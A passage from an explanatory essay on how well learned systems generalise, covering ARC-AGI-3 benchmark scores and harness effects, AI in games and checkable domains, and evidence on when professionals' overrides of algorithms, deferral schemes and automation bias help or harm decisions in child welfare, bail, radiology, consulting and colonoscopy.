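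The score rewards efficient play. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a model finishes it in *a* actions, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. One that finished every level with twice the baseline's actions would score only 25%, so a model with a low score may still have solved many levels. Later levels also carry more weight.

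Scores rose quickly. The table shows results on ARC Prize's standard set-up, starting with the best launch score that The Decoder reported. The score for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at the March release | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% |

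ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a game. The harness shows the model each position, sends its moves to the game and controls how much of the past the model can see.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness deleted the private reasoning a model writes before it acts. It did this after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's own settings keep the reasoning and summarize the record when it gets too long. With those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

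ARC Prize then built a second harness that uses each provider's own way of managing memory, and Astra scored 99.9% on it. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness, 34 points above its best score on the standard one. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison its own launch coverage made, because the scores come from different harnesses.

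Whether the extra memory counts as cheating depends on what the harness contains. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with a harness that people had designed for that game, then 0% on an unfamiliar game. Unlike a setting that only preserves a model's own reasoning, that harness contained knowledge about the task. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. So 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, and 99.9% is probably the better estimate of what Astra can do in ordinary use.

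With the second harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines that baseline as the median among people who finished the level. In March, The Decoder had described a harder baseline, the second-best result among ten first-time players. Astra also cost far more than human testers. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* says the secret set used for these scores has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

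Astra's notes suggest that it worked out how the games behaved. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand of its own. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze, added rules for guards and moving patrols as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is close to the world model that Vafa and colleagues looked for in their orbit network and failed to find. The games suit this approach fairly well, though, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize stresses that the games lack the complexity of the real world and that it is not calling Astra a general intelligence.

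The news site EconoTimes still gave these scores for Astra at the end of October 2026. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even higher score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, but a vendor's test of its own product is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's testing.

### How much of Togelius's argument survives

Julian Togelius, a New York University computer scientist who has long used games to test AI, and his colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that AI's famous victories in games show little about general ability. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarizes their argument. Reinforcement learning produces experts in the exact game they practised, and tree search needs a fast, accurate simulator, which most video games don't provide. Language models that finish well-known games usually have elaborate support built for that game, such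 as tools that interpret the screen and track progress, and they perform much worse without it.

Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes Togelius and colleagues as saying that when a language model is given a new game, "the result is almost certain failure." There was good evidence for this. After adapting an older collection of games for language models, Togelius said in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." Language models did only slightly better on AI GameStore.

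The limit no longer holds in general. Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's secret games without any support built for them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone and won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. These two results are weaker evidence than ARC-AGI-3 because Pokémon is an old and famous game and Slay the Spire 2 has a good deal in common with the original.

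Togelius and colleagues also proposed a much harder test, which none of these results comes close to passing. A system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without training on any of them, in about the time a person needs. According to Popular Science, people usually master even new mechanics in under 10 hours, while a curiosity-driven learning program may need around 37 hours of continuous play to finish one game. Many of the top games also keep moving while the player thinks, whereas ARC-AGI-3 pauses until the player acts.

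Speed remains a serious weakness. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 479*, describes Realtime-Bench, a set of 20 game tasks and 30 web tasks in which a model can fail by acting too late, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. Researchers can run the tasks at normal speed or pause the clock until the model responds, which shows whether it fails because it is too slow or because it can't do the task. Clark concludes that language models are very bad at such time-sensitive tasks.

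SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its general-purpose model Gemini, may be the best counterexample in ordinary video games. It sees the same screen as a player, follows instructions in plain language and uses a keyboard and mouse, so nobody has to connect it to a game's code. Moufarek and Bolton say it achieves "human-like play" in several commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and Popular Science reports that it can also handle games it did not train on.

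SIMA 2 weakens the claim that every new game needs its own engineering. But it does not meet Togelius's challenge, because following a player's instructions is easier than working out what to do and then winning. The evidence also comes from SIMA 2's developer, DeepMind, which still writes about "a truly general gaming agent" as a hypothetical.

### Where a computer can check the answer

Togelius and colleagues argue that language models could write software so well, despite struggling with simple games, because coding is itself a kind of game. It has clear rules and goals, and a programmer finds out quickly whether the code runs and passes its tests. Language models have also trained on an enormous amount of code.

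If that is right, general-purpose models improve fastest under the conditions that helped AlphaZero. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times, run the tests on each attempt, and train it to favour the attempts that passed. The same method works for many mathematics problems, because a program can compare the answer with the correct one or check each step of a proof written in a formal language. These checks avoid the years-long wait for outcomes that the car lender faced.

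Mathematics fits the pattern well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This long-standing problem asks whether every network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of loops that covers each link exactly twice. The model can't have copied the solution to an open problem from its training data, so this is good evidence that its ability extends beyond problems people had already solved, though it had trained heavily on mathematics in general.

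ARC-AGI-3 also fits the pattern of fast progress on tasks with checkable answers. A level is either finished or not, and a developer who builds similar games can let a model practise on them without limit. But these cases cannot show that checkable answers cause fast progress. Benchmarks consist mostly of questions that are easy to mark, so rapid progress is easiest to see on such tasks. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to work on coding. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of economically valuable work, where human experts judge much of the output, but the omission could have many explanations.

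General-purpose models do not always do well where a computer can score the result, or badly where it can't. They did badly on both Realtime-Bench and the AI GameStore games, which can be scored automatically. They have also made some progress on work that no program can mark. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to make a game "a LOT more fun", which it did. In a few weeks he made four games that he enjoyed playing, without looking at their code. This is one programmer's opinion of his own games, but he had not expected the models to manage it. Togelius and colleagues themselves count inventing compelling games as a sign of real intelligence.

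Checkable answers therefore seem to help a lot in training, but they seem neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Much professional work lacks this advantage, because the quality of a legal strategy or a treatment plan may stay uncertain for years. A later section covers consultants who used a language model for such work.

### Fast learning or familiar practice

A high score on an unfamiliar game could mean that the model learns new tasks quickly, or that its developers trained it on something similar. Chollet distinguishes skill from the efficiency of acquiring it. ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of that efficiency, because it counts the actions a model takes inside the game but not its earlier training.

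Keeping the games secret prevents only the crudest form of the problem, training on the test itself. In IBM's *Classic text games are the new frontier for AI benchmarking*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech says of a benchmark made from 1980s text adventures that larger models are more likely to have memorized the games. Because models may also have learned ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports results on them separately and relies mainly on 20 families of unpublished games.

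Even if the benchmark's puzzles are kept secret, a developer can build thousands in the same style. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the benchmark's format became public. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company built such puzzles.

Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, is a partial test of whether general-purpose models escape the limit. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and was statistically tied with two other leading models. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is what training on similar puzzles would produce.

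Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's creators, replied that the weak result might be an isolated case, since Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. That seems a fair objection to drawing much from one game. The difference in overall gains is harder to dismiss, and Ning agrees that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole. Most likely, Opus 5 became somewhat better at unfamiliar puzzles in general and much better at those resembling ARC-AGI-3. Witness results for Opus 5 can't show whether the same is true of Astra, whose score was twice as high.

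People also come to a new game with years of experience with objects, doors and enemies, and Togelius and colleagues observe that designers fit games to human intuition and common sense. A model's success after practice is as real as a person's, but the practice affects what that success predicts. If Astra learns new rules quickly, it should also do well on games built from mechanics that developers had no reason to train it on. If it owes more to practice on similar puzzles, its scores should fall as the mechanics become less like those it practised on, much as FourCastNet's forecasts failed for storms stronger than any in its training data.

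## When a professional's override improves on the system

People who use a learned system will sometimes have good reason to reject its output. Paul Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas over professional judgement, gave the standard example. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor broke his leg this morning, the colleague should disregard the formula.

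The formula's developers could hardly have accounted for the broken leg. Records of a thousand evenings may not contain a single case, which would leave the developers no data to fit a weight to, and a burst pipe or a sick child would also keep the professor at home. A person can work out what each of these facts implies without having seen an example.

An override is a professional's decision to act against a system's output. In Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. The broken leg justifies an override because it is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that he will stay home. Most of what professionals know beyond the data is less clear-cut. A loan officer's impression that an applicant is evasive, for example, may predict very little. Meehl and his colleagues later warned that professionals who are free to depart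 from a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

### Three grounds for an override

In the broken leg case, the professional knows a relevant fact that the system never received. If that kind of fact comes up often enough, developers can add it to the inputs, but otherwise a person has to notice it.

A system can also have all the relevant facts and still be unreliable because its training data contained few similar cases. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones had the same observations of Hurricane Lee as the other versions, and it predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster who knew what the training data lacked and understood how cyclones strengthen would have had reason to distrust that forecast without knowing anything more about Lee.

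The last reason to override a system is that the professional has a goal the system was not given. The pneumonia model correctly predicted that patients with asthma would rarely die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to send such a patient home needs to know what would happen without that care. These overrides are hard to judge afterwards because they can look like mistakes to anyone who counts only the outcome the system predicts.

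### How selective overrides have to be

A professional may have good reason to override the system in some cases without improving results overall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases lie outside the system's competence. The system is right in 95% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the others, while the professional is right in 85% of both. Overriding here means replacing the system's answer with the professional's own, which may be the same.

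| Cases in which the professional overrides | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 922.5 |
| Half of the outside cases and 10% of the ordinary ones | 924.25 |
| Half of the outside cases and 5% of the ordinary ones | 929 |
| All of the outside cases and none of the ordinary ones | 945 |
| All | 850 |

Each override of an outside case gains 0.45 right answers on average, and each override of an ordinary case loses 0.10. If *h* is the share of outside cases that the professional overrides and *f* the share of ordinary ones, the change in the number of right answers is

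$$50h\times0.45-950f\times0.10=22.5h-95f$$

This is positive only if *h*/*f* is greater than 95/22.5, which means the professional must be more than about 4.2 times as likely to override an outside case as an ordinary one. Someone who overrides half of the outside cases breaks even when they override about 11.8% of the ordinary ones, so the 10% in the table leaves very little margin.

More generally, let *q* be the share of cases outside the system's competence, *g* the average gain from overriding one of them, and *l* the average loss from overriding an ordinary case. Overrides raise accuracy if

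$$\frac{h}{f}>\frac{(1-q)\,l}{q\,g}$$

The rarer the exceptions, the more selective the professional has to be. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were outside the system's competence, the required ratio would be 22. The result depends more on selectivity than on overall skill. The professional in the example is about seven percentage points less accurate than the system but can still improve on it by overriding selectively.

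For yes-or-no questions there is a simpler test, which doesn't require anyone to sort cases into ordinary and unusual. When a professional reverses the system's answer, exactly one of the two is right. Reversals therefore raise accuracy if more than half of them are right. (If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the count has to weight them accordingly.)

### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

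A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusual test of whether professionals can tell when a score is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, summarizing the predicted risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was very high, the program also flagged the case, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

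The county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some of the score's inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Staff used their own judgment as well as the faulty scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county offered the family services in more than half of these underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the other cases investigated in that band. Scores that were too high made less difference, except at the top of the scale. Staff investigated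 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault.

Staff were only slightly more likely to reject mistaken flags than flags in general. They rejected 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, a ratio of about 1.3. The break-even ratio of 4.2 doesn't apply here, because it depends on invented accuracy rates and because a family with a mistaken flag may still have needed a visit. Still, the figures don't prove that the overrides improved decisions overall.

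The fault also did not affect cases at random. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a reanalysis with the same main title, compared cases that had the same true score and similar allegations. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. If staff had simply recognized the wrong scores and disregarded them, they would have treated the two groups alike, so the affected cases probably differed in other ways that worried them. The reanalysis also found a slight tendency to follow the program when it wrongly required a supervisor's approval.

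Staff most likely did so well because they had better information than the program. They could hear the caller's account and open the county's records, which still had the correct figures. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would be as good at reading the raw records.

### Judges who override risk scores

Most bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city made decisions worse when they overrode an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

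A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however well she chooses. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores.

Some of those people had been jailed, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. The bail simulation described earlier lacked the same data, and this study also relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Because each judge sees similar defendants, the researchers could plot misconduct against release rates across the 62 judges and extend the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for the defendants below each cut-off on the risk score. Many of the judges already released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line did not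 have to extend far for that group.

At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and roughly 69% (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Among the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. The difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that judges were jailing the riskiest people.

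The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. To find out what set them apart, the researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from those shared facts. Dawes reported that formulas that imitate professionals usually beat them. This was true of the weaker judges, but the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so their departures from their usual pattern must have carried useful information.

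The weaker judges seem to have added mostly noise. They were harder on defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which is much evidence of risk. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

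Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on behaviour suggestive. The size of the better group is also uncertain, since the 10% estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But luck can't explain all the variation, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. Years of experience did not predict who would do better. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background characteristic made a clear difference.

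Different goals probably don't explain the judges' poor results either. The law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, and the findings were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

The judges' written report on each defendant included information that the algorithm didn't use, such as the detailed charges, the address and, in about a tenth of cases, a warning such as signs of mental illness or a threat to others. But they usually decided from that report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had the caller's account, and their program had faulty inputs, so they probably had more to add than the judges did. A doctor who examines a patient is probably closer to the hotline staff than to these judges, though that would need testing.

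### When the score answers a different question

Unlike these two studies, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomized access to a risk score, in a trial with 4,681 children reported to a child protection agency. Teams of about five workers chose which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also see a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years.

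Children's hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower where teams had access to the score. These teams chose better among children with similar scores, though they investigated about as many families as before and no more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to recent changes in the family. The score covered only a family's history. The agency had deliberately left out the current allegation, so workers knew that assessing it was their job.

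Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were also pursuing a different goal from the one the score was designed for. A child may be at high risk of foster care but gain nothing from another visit, perhaps because the agency already knows the family well. The score estimates risk, but a team with limited visits needs to know where a visit would reduce that risk most.

The trial compared teams with and without the score, so it is good evidence that the score helped workers but weaker evidence that workers improved on the score. No families had their cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers estimated that outcome by assuming that the agency would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom this rule would drop would be no worse off without a visit. Teams with the score did slightly better than this best case,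 but the difference could easily be chance. A clearer difference was that the rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did without the score.

A rule requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children would probably have added little. Teams without the tool chose not to investigate some children with the top score of 20, and later harm among those children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. For teams with the tool, the figure was only about 0.1 above, so they were already finding most of the children such a rule would catch.

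### Systems that pass cases to a person

Developers can also have the system abstain from some cases and refer them to a professional. The system then has to select which cases to refer, instead of the professional having to notice a bad output. If it refers half of the 50 outside cases and 5% of the ordinary ones, and the professional is right in 85% of those, the total is again 929.

The simplest way to decide which cases to pass to a professional is to set a confidence threshold. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. If the probabilities are accurate and the professional has an 85% chance of being right on each case, the system should keep the cases where its confidence is above 85% and pass on the rest. When the professional's time is expensive, the threshold should be lower.

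Something similar can happen without anyone designing it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores.

A threshold works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. Suppose the system in the example reports 95% confidence on all 1,000 cases. Its overall accuracy is 92.25%, close enough that a developer might not worry about the difference. Yet the system is right in only 40% of the outside cases, and no threshold can separate them from the others because they all have the same confidence.

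Developers can instead try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly, either by measuring how far a new case lies from the nearest training examples or by training several versions of a model and referring cases to a professional when the versions disagree. The ten versions of the eye-disease network, for example, might disagree on images from a new type of camera. Both methods produce false alarms, because a system may handle an unusual input correctly.

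Checks on a system's inputs also miss cases in which the inputs look ordinary, and they can't reveal a fact that the inputs leave out. Hurricane Lee probably looked much like other storms on the day before it strengthened, so a check might have found nothing odd. The professor with the broken leg is the extreme case, because every fact in the formula is the same as it was the week before.

Learning to defer takes the professional's strengths into account as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it as a model that chooses between predicting and deferring according to its own accuracy and the person's. In a typical version, developers train a gate alongside the predictor *f*. Let *d* be 1 if the gate passes a case on and 0 if it doesn't, *m* the professional's answer, and *c* the cost of the professional's time. Training then reduces the average of

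$$(1-d)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+d\,\big[\ell(m,y)+c\big]$$

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time on two kinds of scan, while a radiologist is right 95% of the time on one and 60% on the other. A confidence threshold treats both kinds alike, but a trained gate would send the radiologist only the kind that the radiologist reads better than the system does.

To train the gate, developers need both the professional's answers and the true outcomes on the same cases, and courts and child protection agencies often lack the outcomes. The gate also learns how accurate particular people are, so one trained on the average bail judge would rarely hand over a case, even to the few judges who beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many such judges there were, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

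### How a shortcut produces confident errors

All of these methods can fail when a network has learned a shortcut. Suppose half of a network's training X-rays show pneumonia, and a metal marker appears on 99% of those and 1% of the rest. The marker then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 99. A new patient's X-ray has the marker, but the lungs look fairly healthy, which divides the odds by 5. If the network treats the two as independent clues, the odds are 99 to 5, and it gives a 95% chance of pneumonia.

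Suppose the image comes from a hospital that puts the same marker on every X-ray. The marker carries no information there. If the share of sick patients is the same, the correct odds of illness are 1 to 5, or a chance of about 17%. The network gives a high probability because the marker was reliable in training.

A threshold of 85% would let this prediction through. A detector of unfamiliar inputs probably would too, because the training data included many images with that marker and fairly healthy-looking lungs. A gate trained on the same data would have learned to accept such images, since nearly all of them came from patients with pneumonia.

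A radiologist who looked at the lungs might well catch the error, but under any of these schemes she would never see the image. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could correct faulty scores because every case came to them. A hospital that sends radiologists only the cases where the system has low confidence loses that protection, unless it also has them read a random sample of the rest.

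## How well professionals oversee these systems in practice

People usually keep a professional in charge of a learned system because they expect the two together to do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with the system's help. On average, people with the system's help did worse than the better of the two alone.

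To combine results from very different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation:

$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score of the pairs}-\text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

A *g* of 0.5 means that the pairs scored half a standard deviation higher.

| Pairs compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
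| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, on decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 |

The first row is somewhat encouraging for a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge for legal reasons, since the systems helped people a good deal. But an organisation free to choose would usually have done better, on the outcomes measured, by using the person or the system alone, whichever was stronger. Some of the average loss may come from the method of comparison, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever was raised by luck. The gain on creative tasks could also be due to chance.

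One set of experiments suggests why the person's own ability matters so much. People classified pictures of birds or picked out fake hotel reviews, with advice from a system that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the advice. People judging reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the advice, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

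If the errors of people and system were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19) and about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). People got most of the available benefit on the birds and much less on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the system. That would fit the previous section's calculation, in which overrides helped only if the professional chose them selectively enough.

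In more than 95% of the arrangements studied, the system gave its output and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the system in advance. They showed a small average gain, but with so few results it could easily be chance. Showing people an explanation, or the system's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, a newer kind of system that produces text, images and other content. Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, so the original finding looks more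 solid. Pairs also tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments might explain this.

Most experiments are also short. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people can't adapt how they work with a system if they have little chance to learn. A radiologist who has learned over several years which cancers a program misses might do better than a volunteer in their first afternoon with it.

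### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for it with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested, then chose one themselves from the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

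| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| A great deal (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 70%. The less experienced radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected enough of the right ones to do worse than the supposed system, while the most experienced roughly matched it.

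The gap between right and wrong suggestions probably overstates automation bias somewhat. The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms, some of which may have been harder to read anyway. Ten correct suggestions in a row also encourage trust, although a good system would do the same in a hospital. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later study with subtler errors, in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category and the six radiologists often followed the altered ratings too.

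Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how a commercial program's real mistakes affected mammogram readers. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without help, then examined the same ones with the program six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it.

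The readers resisted the opposite error, false alarms. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the program wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want developers to concentrate on missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But they warn against adding prompts. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

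Both changes would be expected if the readers had simply called back fewer women in the second round, for any reason. The study could have tested this by having a second group read the mammograms twice without the program. Eye-tracking offers some support for automation bias, because the readers' gaze settled on fewer points per second when the program had missed a cancer, but the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47).

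That test was designed so that nearly half of the program's outputs were wrong, so a hospital can't decide from the results whether to use it. Suppose a program misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers. If the readers' detection rate on those 100 falls from 71% to 39%, they miss 32 more. Raising their detection rate on the other 900 by 3.6 percentage points would make up for this. Readers can therefore find more cancers overall with the program, even if automation bias is severe in the cases where it fails.

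### Consultants and physicians with language models

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The system was the April 2023 version of GPT-4, a general-purpose model far weaker than those of 2026.

About half the consultants worked on an 18-part task, planning a new shoe from first ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The weaker half of the consultants gained the most.

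The others advised an imaginary company on which of its brands could grow most. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given all the material and the instructions. Some of the consultants who had GPT-4 also received videos and documents on how to use it well.

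| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training materials | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The graders who judged coherence did not know the right answer. Even among wrong recommendations, they gave higher marks to those written with GPT-4. A manager who reads a well-argued report may therefore be less likely to notice that its conclusion is wrong.

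The training materials slightly improved consultants' work on the shoe task, where GPT-4 was useful. On the brand case, consultants who had the materials did worse than those who had only GPT-4, though the difference could be due to chance. The materials may have made people rely on GPT-4 more, whether or not it was right.

The researchers adjusted the case through several rounds of pretests, so the lower scores don't show how often a consultant would meet such a task. A newer model might well solve the case. The experiment is better evidence about people. Many of these highly selected professionals, doing familiar work, could not tell that the model's output had misled them.

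A later trial found much the same among doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes how 44 physicians worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course evidently did not fully protect them from being misled, though the trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group.

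### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Professionals who oversee a system have to notice what it misses, and they might get worse at this if the system detects most problems for them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

Four centres in Poland introduced a program that highlights possible growths on the screen, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the program, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

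The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The association with the program remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

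A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the program's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or the doctors may have been busier. Data from similar centres that never introduced the program would have helped, because a general change would have shown up there too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions that other factors might have influenced the findings.

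Even if the program caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to its help might search less carefully on a day without it, but recover quickly once it is gone for good. Budzyń and colleagues write of a possible effect on doctors' behaviour. The result is the same for a patient examined without the program, but lost skill and less careful searching would need different remedies.

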